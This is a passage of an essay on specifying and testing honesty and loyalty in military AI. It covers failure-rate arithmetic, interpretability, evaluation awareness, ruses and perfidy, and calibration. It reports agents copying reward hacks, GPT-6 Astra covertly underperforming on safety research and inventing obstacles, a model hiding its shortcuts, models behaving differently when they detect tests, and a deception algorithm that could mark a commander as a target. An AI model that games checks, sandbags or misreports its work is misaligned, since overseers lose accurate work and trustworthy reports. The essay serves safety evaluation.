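If a machine fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. A machine with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a worse machine has a smaller chance. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n at that confidence level. For the sentry that fired ten thousand rounds on a range and reported every one, this means a rate of missed reports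 below about 1 in 3,300 under the conditions of that range. If there is one failure, testers need about 4,750 trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that military AI should meet the kind of numerical limits engineers already use for other dangerous systems. Its example is safety integrity levels, which set how often a safety function may fail when needed. At the strictest level, it may fail between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the time. Demonstrating even the looser end of that range, 1 in 10,000, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. An army could run that many trials of a reporting system but would struggle to do so with an expensive missile.

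Sifakis gives a target of about one failure in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks in continuous operation. By the same arithmetic, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show that a system meets it. Running day and night, one machine would take 34,000 years and a thousand machines would take 34. Simulation is faster, but Sifakis objects that simulated miles mean little unless somebody shows how they correspond to real ones.

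A comparison with people is much easier to pass. Fourteen trials without a mistake would be enough to support the claim that a drone does better than John Danaher's hypothetical soldier, who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their objection is strongest if an army makes ten thousand copies of the drone.

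These rates are also averages, while a disposition is about how a system behaves in particular conditions. Suppose a sentry falsifies its report whenever it has bad news and the radio has just recovered from jamming, and that this combination arises in one shift in 100,000. A test of 3,000 ordinary shifts would have a 97 percent chance of missing the behavior. Testers would have to suspect the combination first and then stage it.

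Engineers often test only the hardest cases to save effort, which can miss failures in easier ones. Sifakis reports that in simulations of four open autopilots for cars, an autopilot that handled a difficult scenario could fail after the experimenters removed some of the surrounding vehicles. Similarly, a sentry might misreport a minor incident, such as the death of a goat, even if it reports a massacre accurately.

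Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Comparing shots with reports is easy, but somebody has to judge whether a language model's summary of a battle is misleading. Several graders who do not know which model wrote a summary may agree closely if they have a standard to apply, so Sifakis goes too far in thinking that results on questions such as bias and fairness have no objective value. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) lists fairness among the qualities that lack such standards. General benchmarks are a poor substitute. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can select targets. Ronald Arkin and colleagues propose readiness levels that do tie each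 test to a mission, although they depend heavily on simulation.

### Looking inside a model

As a language model works, its artificial neurons produce numbers called activations. The model has no list of beliefs for an engineer to read, but if researchers could tell from its activations what it takes to be true, they could compare that with what it writes. They would then have both halves of Sifakis's formula.

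The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a researcher who records a model's activations while it processes many texts about cats, then averages them. The average defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researcher can later measure how far new activations point that way. A probe for honesty would use examples of truthful and untruthful statements, but it might respond to something that often accompanies lies in those examples, such as fiction or hostile language. Researchers have also tried to detect lies with more elaborate maps of a model's concepts, but according to Astral Codex Ten these generally did no better than simpler methods.

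A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes training one copy of Claude to describe an activation and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. The words may not mean what a human reader would take them to mean, because two copies trained together could come to use words with private meanings. Still, the translations helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

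Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that interpretability tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

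Lindsey gives a reason these tools are increasingly needed. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of deception. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A staff officer who reads such a model's reasoning may miss the part that determined its advice.

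Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful, and claimed in October 2026 that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the work important but the excitement excessive, because the work did not show that researchers would soon solve interpretability. Even if researchers understand individual neurons, dishonesty may also remain hidden in how thousands of them interact.

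This work suggests that Sifakis's "perhaps impossible" is too pessimistic, but its results are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a monitor indicates that a model represented a lorry as unarmed while writing "armed vehicle", the army has good reason to investigate. But a negative result doesn't prove that the model is honest, because the monitor may have missed a lie. Audits for hidden loyalty have the same limitation.

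### Enemies, updates and recognisable tests

Ordinary tests measure how often a machine fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose a drone mistakes one truck in 1,000 for an ambulance because mud on the roof has formed an unusual pattern. An enemy who discovers this can paint the pattern on every truck. The one-in-1,000 rate is still correct for mud that lands by chance, but it no longer predicts what the drone will do in the war.

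A proof is harder to attack directly, so an enemy would look for something it doesn't cover, such as the camera or the code that authenticates commands. An enemy might also alter a model after engineers inspect it. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that commercial models in military systems create such openings, because their supply chain may give outsiders access to their data and parameters.

Conditions can change between testing and use even without an enemy's interference. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. The arm seemed to meet some of them in simulation, but tests on physical equipment revealed limitations that had not appeared there. A probe for dishonesty could fail in the same way if researchers built it from polite English conversations and an army then used it on terse reports full of code words.

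If a machine continues to learn after deployment, the count of failure-free trials should restart from zero after any update that could affect every decision. Chance and colleagues write that existing standards mostly assume that requirements stay fixed and that testing ends before use. They recommend also checking such systems during operation. A separate program could compare each of the sentry's shots with the reports for as long as the robot was in service. It would catch a missing report soon after the shot, but it could not detect that a report had left out a lorry unless another sensor had recorded the lorry.

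Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is a problem mainly for language models. A model in a headquarters exercise might detect invented place names, unusually tidy reports or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to deceive. If it behaves honestly because it has detected a test, then 3,000 staged opportunities to lie show only how it behaves in tests. Fletcher's test of loyalty, in which a rival tries to draw someone away, has the same weakness if the model can detect that the rival is an examiner.

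The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of research on this problem. The model often recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The original results therefore overstated how well the model would behave in situations it took to be real. The study shows that inspecting a model's internal activity can help correct a test, although researchers can suppress only the signs of recognition they have found.

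A sentry that follows written rules is much less likely than a language model to behave differently in a test than in battle. If none of its inputs distinguish the two, its behavior cannot differ between them, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the program. An army could hide tests of a language model among its real work, for example by adding a false damage report to the day's messages to see whether the model passes it on. But an officer might then act on the false report.

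### When machines copy each other

The arithmetic of testing assumes that one trial does not affect another. But armies may want language models to work in groups, reading and building on each other's reports. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested what happens to rule-breaking in such groups, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one working session of a language model that could read files, write code and run tests. In the longer experiments, Vaid counted the same agent again in each round.

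Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that recognised particular test inputs. Agents that could not complete the task were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label marking each submission as accepted or rejected.

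GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a statement in the team instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents who read that statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and did not read it.

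Ninety-four percent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still broke the rule.

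Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. But none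 of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The experiments with planted records are the best evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. It is less certain why. Agents often wrote that the team had accepted the approach before, and the label clearly mattered. But a teammate's cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. Vaid used a probe to look for a sense of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw an unlabelled one scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak support for the idea that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission.

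Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. By the arithmetic above, 84 trials without a failure support only the claim that its cheating rate is below about 3.5 percent, assuming the trials were independent. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

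All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows that an agent can also start cheating unprompted. In the study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One found a weakness in the software that checked proofs, and a way to exploit it spread through a shared library and private messages. Some agents inspected the suspicious proofs, warned the others and proposed repairs, so these channels can also help to expose cheating.

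Nobody has shown that models assessing bomb damage would behave like Vaid's programmers, but they plausibly could. One model could mark a target "destroyed" without checking the video, and an automatic check might accept the entry because every box was filled in. The unchecked entry would then be available to other models in the shared record. An army that had tested each model alone would have measured its honesty in conditions that no longer applied. A functionalist can describe such a model as honest when it works alone and unreliable when it works with others, but an officer who calls a sergeant honest means much more than that.

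Armies could therefore test models in the groups they will work in, and include teammates that cheat. The timing of acceptance also matters. In one of Vaid's experiments, 82 percent of agents cheated despite an honest teammate's warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. A headquarters could, for example, keep a damage report out of the shared record until somebody had compared it with the video, but this would lose some of the speed the models were meant to provide.

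## Honesty: truthful to commanders, deceptive to enemies

An accurate damage report helps a commander, but it also helps an enemy who intercepts it. Armies therefore want machines that tell their commanders the truth and deceive the enemy. A specification that forbade all false statements would stop a robot from sending fake radio traffic to draw fire away from a convoy. If the specification also required the robot to volunteer useful information, the robot would have to tell an enemy patrol which road the convoy was on.

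The specification therefore has to state who the robot must be truthful to. It could list people such as the robot's commanders, allied units, medics and anyone investigating an attack, and treat enemy forces separately. Civilians need their own entry, because a false warning can send them towards the fighting.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows some deception of enemies. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses, which mislead an enemy or tempt them to act recklessly without breaking the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be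 a civilian.

A ruse can involve as blatant a lie as perfidy does, but only perfidy involves a false claim to protection from attack. If a robot plays recordings of tank engines behind a hill, the enemy misjudges where the tanks are and may lose a battle because of it. If the robot instead approaches under a white flag and then explodes, enemy soldiers learn to shoot at white flags, and the next people to carry one may really be surrendering.

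Some tricks are harder to classify when a machine performs them. A soldier who pretends to be wounded in order to kill the enemy commits perfidy. But enemy soldiers have no legal duty to spare a broken robot, so a ground robot that lies still until they walk past is probably using a ruse. If the robot played the sound of a crying child to bring them closer, it would exploit their belief that a civilian needed protection, which looks much more like perfidy.

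The requirement of intent is hard to apply to systems that learn. A supply robot might learn in simulation to drive close behind ambulances because it comes under fire less often there. Nobody intended this, and the robot arguably has no intentions of its own, so a court might hesitate to call the behaviour perfidy, even though it endangers real ambulances as much as a deliberate tactic would. Engineers can avoid this problem by forbidding the conduct whatever its cause. Article 38 of the protocol similarly forbids improper use of the red cross emblem without requiring any intent to betray.

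Prohibitions on using emblems, white flags, surrender signals and distress calls would fit easily into Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. They would be less reliable for a language model that writes fake messages, because a message can suggest in countless ways that a vehicle is carrying wounded people.

### A robot that lays a false trail

Around 2010, Alan Wagner and Arkin built robots that could decide when to deceive. Arkin and colleagues describe the method and define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition comes from research on animals and doesn't require intention, so an insect that looks like a leaf counts as deceiving.

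The robot starts with a table that lists what it and the other party would gain or lose from each combination of their actions. From this table it calculates two numbers. Interdependence, α, measures how much the robot's result depends on what the other party does. Correspondence, β, measures how far the interests of the two agree. The situation warrants deception if

α > k₁ and β < k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are thresholds. In other words, the robot should consider deceiving someone who can greatly affect its results and whose interests conflict with its own.

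In one example, the robot is about to hide from an enemy in the left-hand corridor of three. If the enemy searches that corridor, the robot scores −10 and the enemy +10. If the enemy searches either of the others, the scores are reversed. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the enemy action that would hurt it most, which is to search the left corridor.
2. It draws up the table that it wants the enemy to believe, in which searching the left corridor looks less rewarding than it is and the alternatives look more rewarding.
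3. For each false signal that it can produce, it uses a model of the enemy to predict which table the enemy would come to believe.
4. It produces the signal whose predicted table is closest to the one it wants, such as muddy tracks leading to the centre corridor.
5. It hides on the left.

Wagner and Arkin tested the idea by having two real robots play hide-and-seek. The hider knocked over coloured markers on the way towards one hiding place and then went to another. It deceived the seeker in 75 percent of 20 trials and failed when it did not knock over the right markers. A hider that drove straight to its hiding place would have left an accurate trail, so it is a fairer baseline than a seeker guessing at random among the three hiding places, which would have missed the hider two times in three. The seeker also took the markers at face value, which a soldier who had seen the trick before would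 not do.

The two conditions for deception do not mention an enemy, so a commander can meet them too. Suppose a commander grounds any drone that hits the wrong target, and a drone's program gives a high value to staying in the air. The drone's result then depends on the commander, and their interests conflict, so the program would classify the commander as someone to deceive. Arkin and colleagues also suggest that a rescue robot might deceive a panicking victim to calm them, and that a care robot might deceive a patient with Alzheimer's disease to get them proper treatment. They urge professional societies to discuss what rules should constrain the designers of such robots. For military robots, one such rule would be that the program must check who the listener is before calculating α and β.

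### Specifying an honest strike report

Suppose a drone has fired a missile at an enemy lorry parked beside a barn and must now report to the officer who ordered the attack. A minimal requirement takes Joseph Sifakis's formula for dishonesty and adds the listener, so that for any statement p the drone must never satisfy

says(drone, p, officer) ∧ knows(drone, ¬p)

If the drone's camera shows the lorry driving away unharmed and the drone reports "lorry destroyed", it breaks this requirement.

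Now suppose that dust hides the yard. From the missile's last recorded position, the drone's software puts the chance of a hit at 20 percent, yet the drone reports "lorry destroyed". It doesn't know that the missile missed, so the formula does not apply. If the missile hit after all, the formula could not apply however confident the drone was of a miss, because nobody can know something that is false. Replacing knowledge with belief catches both versions. If P(p) is the probability that the drone's own software gives to p, the requirement now forbids

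says(drone, p, officer) ∧ P(p) < ½

A drone can obey this rule and still mislead the officer with true statements. Suppose it saw two people run into the barn just before the missile destroyed the lorry and brought down the barn roof. It reports "lorry destroyed, no people visible in the yard", and the officer concludes that nobody was hurt. The specification must therefore also forbid intent to mislead. The drone must not choose a message because it expects the officer to draw a conclusion that the drone's software rates as probably false.

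Engineers can define intent functionally, without assuming that the system has a mind. In Wagner and Arkin's program, they could point to the step that selects a signal for the false belief it will produce. A learned system has no such identifiable step, but testers can vary what the officer already knows and see whether the system's reports change. If a drone mentions the barn only when a second drone is also watching the barn, that is good evidence that the first drone selects its reports for their effect on the officer. It would then resemble the sergeant who reported accurately only because the officer had another source.

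A drone can also leave out important facts without choosing to mislead. Suppose the report form has fields only for the target, so the drone enters "lorry destroyed". The statement is true, but it omits that two people may be under the roof. To catch this omission, the specification needs a duty to volunteer what matters, and therefore a test of what matters. Under one test from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a fact matters if knowing it would lead the officer to a better decision.

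For example, suppose the officer must decide whether to send medics. In this invented case, saving a survivor has a value of 100, and sending the team subtracts 10. An officer who doesn't know about the people in the barn might put the chance of a survivor at 2 percent. Sending the team then has an expected value of 0.02 × 100 − 10 = −8, so the officer keeps it back. If the drone's information raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected value becomes 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, and the officer sends the team. The information is therefore worth 20, and a drone that must report every fact worth more than 5 would have to mention the barn.

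To apply this rule, the drone needs an estimate of the officer's priorities and of what the officer already knows. Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the drone will send the officer too much detail and may give away its position by transmitting for too long. The duty has to continue after the first report. If the dust clears and the lorry turns out to be intact, the drone must send a correction.

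Finally, suppose the drone reports both the barn and the lorry, and adds that it is 95 percent certain the lorry is destroyed. Its software did calculate that probability, and the report omits nothing, but claims the drone makes with this much certainty are true only 60 percent of the time. Officers who rely on them will be overconfident. The remaining requirement is calibration, which means that the drone's stated confidence should match its accuracy, so that about 95 percent of the claims it makes with 95 percent confidence are true.

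Testers can measure calibration by sorting past reports into groups according to their stated confidence. If group k contains nₖ of the N reports, states a confidence of rₖ and is right a fraction aₖ of the time, the average error is

Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − rₖ|

Suppose half of the drone's reports claim 95 percent confidence and the other half claim 60 percent, but both halves are right 60 percent of the time. The error is then ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0 = 0.175.

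Reports can have a low calibration error without being useful. If missiles hit 70 percent of the time, a drone that reports "70 percent" after every strike without looking is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, can distinguish this drone from one that looks. It is the average of (r − o)², where r is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The drone that never looks scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A drone that looks, and correctly gives half its strikes a 95 percent chance of success and the other half 45 percent, scores about 0.15.

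Engineers could train a drone on the Brier score without rewarding overconfidence. If the drone assigns probability q to an event but reports r, its expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is lowest, and therefore best, when r = q. This method works only for reports that somebody later checks, and an army seldom searches every building a drone reports on.

Whether calibration is part of honesty is debatable. Most people would call a soldier who sincerely overestimates the damage careless rather than dishonest. The officer needs protection against both faults, and engineers can tell them apart in a drone if its software produces a readable probability. If the software computes 60 percent and the drone reports 95, the drone is misstating its own belief, which is dishonest. A drone that computes and reports 95 percent but is right only 60 percent of the time is honest but poorly calibrated.

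These four requirements protect the officer, while the enemy is protected only by the ban on perfidy. But a false message meant for the enemy may also reach friendly forces. If the drone broadcasts a false report that a battalion is moving north, a friendly unit may believe it, or a language model in the headquarters may copy it into a shared record as fact. Before sending a false message, the drone should therefore record the ruse in a log that its commanders can read. This rule is simple enough to verify with a model checker, unlike much of what honesty requires. The checker could show that the message-sending program never sends a deliberate ruse without first logging it.

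### Testing what language models say under pressure

A language model has no list of probabilities for engineers to compare with its reports. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get around this by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it asserts otherwise. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5 percent in 2020. The test has three stages:

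1. The model receives a prompt that gives it an incentive to say something false about the fact, for example in a press statement.
2. Separately, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If its answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
3. A second language model identifies what each answer asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

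A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. A model that holds a false belief and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest, like the drone whose software computes the wrong probability.

The models that Ren and colleagues tested lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but did not lie less. On a scale from −1 to 1, computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, so they are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 lie, but they show that an army cannot infer honesty from a high score on factual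 knowledge.

MASK covers only part of what an officer needs from a strike report. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded omissions, and they did not test for intent to mislead because they had built it into the situations. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and evasions do not count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

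The benchmark also treats every audience alike. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses, including private instructions that give the model the facts but encourage it to tell the user a false story, and requests to generate disinformation. An army preparing a lawful ruse might give a model very similar instructions. A model with a perfect MASK score might therefore refuse to help with the ruse, and a model that helped would lose points for it.

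In a military version of the test, evaluators could give a model the sensor record of a strike and ask in neutral terms whether the missile damaged the barn. They could then ask it to write a report to a commander who badly wants a success and, separately, a false message to the enemy. The model would pass if its report mentioned the barn and agreed with its first answer, and if it wrote the false message but labelled it as false in its own side's records.

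Researchers also measure how readily models decline to answer when they lack the answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model with a high rate tends to guess instead of declining. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the rate was 15 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 54 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although the two scored the same on the company's general index. Two models can therefore seem equally capable but differ greatly in how often they would give an officer a confident wrong answer.

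### What users count as honesty

A questionnaire for users offers another way to measure a model's honesty. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, tried to find out which traits people perceive in chatbots. They divided machine honesty into four facets:

- *Openness of intentions* means explaining which goals the system is pursuing and what it can do.
- *Transparency* means explaining where and how it processes data.
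- *Compliance* means being clear about its limits, especially legal ones.
- *Manipulativeness*, which counts against honesty, means influencing users in the system's own favour, for instance by misleading them.

The researchers then asked people to rate chatbots on about 90 statements and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. In the first experiment, 172 people rated chatbots that recommended films, and no honesty group appeared. In another, 135 people rated chatbots that helped them recognise fraudulent emails. An honesty group appeared, but it contained only statements about transparency and compliance. In both experiments, statements about manipulation and controlling behaviour fell into a separate group, which the researchers called Machiavellianism.

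As a result, the final questionnaire's honesty scale leaves out the statement "The system lies to the user". A chatbot could get the top honesty score by explaining how it stores data and what its limits are, even if users also said that it lied to them. The honesty and Machiavellianism groups were only weakly correlated (−0.12) in the second of these experiments. An army that bought a model because users rated it "honest" would need to check whether they had rated how well it explained its data storage and limits or whether it lied.

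The samples were small, and users have little chance to catch a film chatbot or an email assistant in a lie. Dregger and colleagues say the Machiavellianism group needs confirmation because they had not predicted it. But the result makes sense. Disclosing how a system works is different from telling the truth about a barn, and the specification for the strike report covers only truth-telling. Users' ratings also cannot reveal a lie that the users believed.

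Asking the models to rate themselves is no better. Dregger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Contreras in which language models gave consistent answers about their own personalities, but those answers generally did not predict how human observers rated the models' behaviour.

### Poor work and shortcuts that models do not mention

The lies MASK measures concern facts about the world. Officers would also need a model to be honest about its own work, where the most common fault may be omission. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied covert actions, which they defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". This definition includes omissions, but only deliberate ones. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 percent in their tests.

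A newer model showed the problem in a different form. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some research without telling the people who had asked for it. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

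To test this, OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair did the same thing and only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

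OpenAI then removed sessions from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap of 6 percentage points. Removing open refusals reduced it to 5 points, and also removing sessions in which Astra's written reasoning revealed a decision to withhold help reduced it to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 only after OpenAI removed every session in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the doubts were related to the poor work, but it does not prove that they caused it, since Astra may have expressed doubts mostly about tasks it would have done badly anyway. OpenAI found stronger evidence when it changed the instructions to tell Astra to be careful, which widened the gap by half.

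In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capability requests. OpenAI thinks these rates may be too low, because most of the gap in the experiment came from sessions where the reasoning showed no such decision. In one case described by IT之家, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left out the reasoning and decided not to mention this in its summary. Inventing an obstacle would break the belief requirement for the strike report, and the undisclosed omission from the export would break the duty to volunteer information.

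OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Many of the tasks looked harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the model was uncomfortable with such work rather than malicious. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. A staff model asked to plan an attack would face far more troubling tasks than Astra did. Nanda's point matters more to a commander, who can replace a model that refuses but may act on a bad plan that looks like the model's best effort.

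Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that made a model less open. Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts cover what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, even though a 61 percent fall in openly discussed shortcuts looked like an improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

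An army could accidentally train a system to hide harm to civilians. Arkin's ethical adaptor takes weapons away from a robot when the robot reports unexpected civilian harm. The adaptor follows fixed rules, so it can't learn to avoid this by leaving harm unreported. But if a learned system wrote the reports and was rewarded for completing missions, each honest report of civilian harm could reduce its reward by removing weapons it needed. Training would then favour reports that left the harm out. A safer design would take evidence of harm from other sensors and train the reporting system only on whether its reports were accurate and complete.

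None of these experiments involved a weapon. A drone that fills in a fixed form cannot invent an obstacle that the form has no field for, and it has no ethical doubts about its target. Its false reports are more likely to come from bad images or a badly designed form. The experiments are more relevant to language models in a headquarters, but even there the percentages will not apply, because the tasks and instructions would be different. The experiments also do not show whether a model that an army had trained to deceive an enemy would remain truthful to the army's own officers.

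### Candour that costs something

Dregger and colleagues cite the psychologist Sampo Paunonen's account of human honesty, in which people refrain from stealing, cheating and deceiving even when honesty may harm them. The specification for the strike report doesn't mention harm to the one who reports. A soldier who admits giving the wrong coordinates and destroying the barn may lose a promotion or face a court martial, while a drone has no career or freedom to lose.

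Officers believe a soldier's confession partly because people seldom invent a mistake that could end their career. The confession is therefore strong evidence that the mistake happened. A drone risks nothing by admitting a mistake, so its admission is persuasive only if the officer has some other reason to think its reports are accurate, such as a test record or a proof about its program. But the drone also has no reason to hide its mistakes, so the officer may get more admissions from a fleet of drones than from a platoon.

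Training can give a machine something that works like a reason to hide its mistakes, as happened in Google's accident. Testers could therefore test for a functional kind of candour by checking whether a model still discloses a shortcut when disclosure lowers its score. A functionalist would call a model candid if it reliably did so. A sceptic would answer that a lower score is not a loss to the model, and that people admire the soldier for knowingly accepting a loss to tell the truth.

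Soldiers can also be candid about their judgments, as well as the facts. A soldier may tell the officer that the attack should not have happened, even though no report form has a place for this and the officer does not want to hear it.

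## Loyalty: to a person, a chain of command or the law

If a soldier criticises an attack, an officer might see the criticism as disloyal, or as loyal to the unit or the country. People use "loyalty" to mean both obedience and a commitment that sometimes leads to disobedience. An engineer building a loyal robot must therefore find out which kind of loyalty the army wants.

### Obedience, resistance to capture and loyalty

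Obedience means carrying out the orders of people entitled to give them. It is the easiest of these qualities to test, since testers can issue orders and check whether the system carries them out.

Resistance to capture means that nobody else can make the machine work for them. One common protection is a digital signature, which works as follows:

1. The army generates two linked numbers, a secret key that creates signatures and a public key that checks them.
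2. An officer's terminal uses the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of an order, a serial number and an expiry time.
3. The drone checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a word of the order, the check fails.
4. The drone also rejects expired orders and serial numbers it has seen before, so an enemy cannot record a genuine order and broadcast it again later.

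An enemy who captures the drone finds only the public key, which cannot sign anything, but with enough time they might replace the key or the whole program. Signatures also don't help if the enemy forces a captured officer to sign, or sends false satellite signals so that the drone lands on the wrong airfield. Like George Fletcher's guard dog with the steak, the drone in the second case has failed its owner without betraying anyone, because it was obeying its own side's order to fly home.

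Loyalty proper requires more than either. John Kleinig defines it as persisting in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when this requires sacrifice. A functionalist would leave out the need to value the attachment and require a machine to keep serving its principals, the people or institutions it acts for, when its orders don't cover a situation or something influences it to do otherwise.

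Suppose a supply robot has orders to take fuel to a depot, and its cameras show that enemy soldiers control it. An obedient robot that nobody can capture might still drive in and hand over the fuel, whereas a loyal driver would stop and call headquarters. A machine can also pass every test of obedience and reject every forged order while serving somebody else. If a planning model carried out all its tasks but quietly steered contracts towards one company, it would have a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance the interests of someone other than its declared principals.

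### A drone that will not change sides

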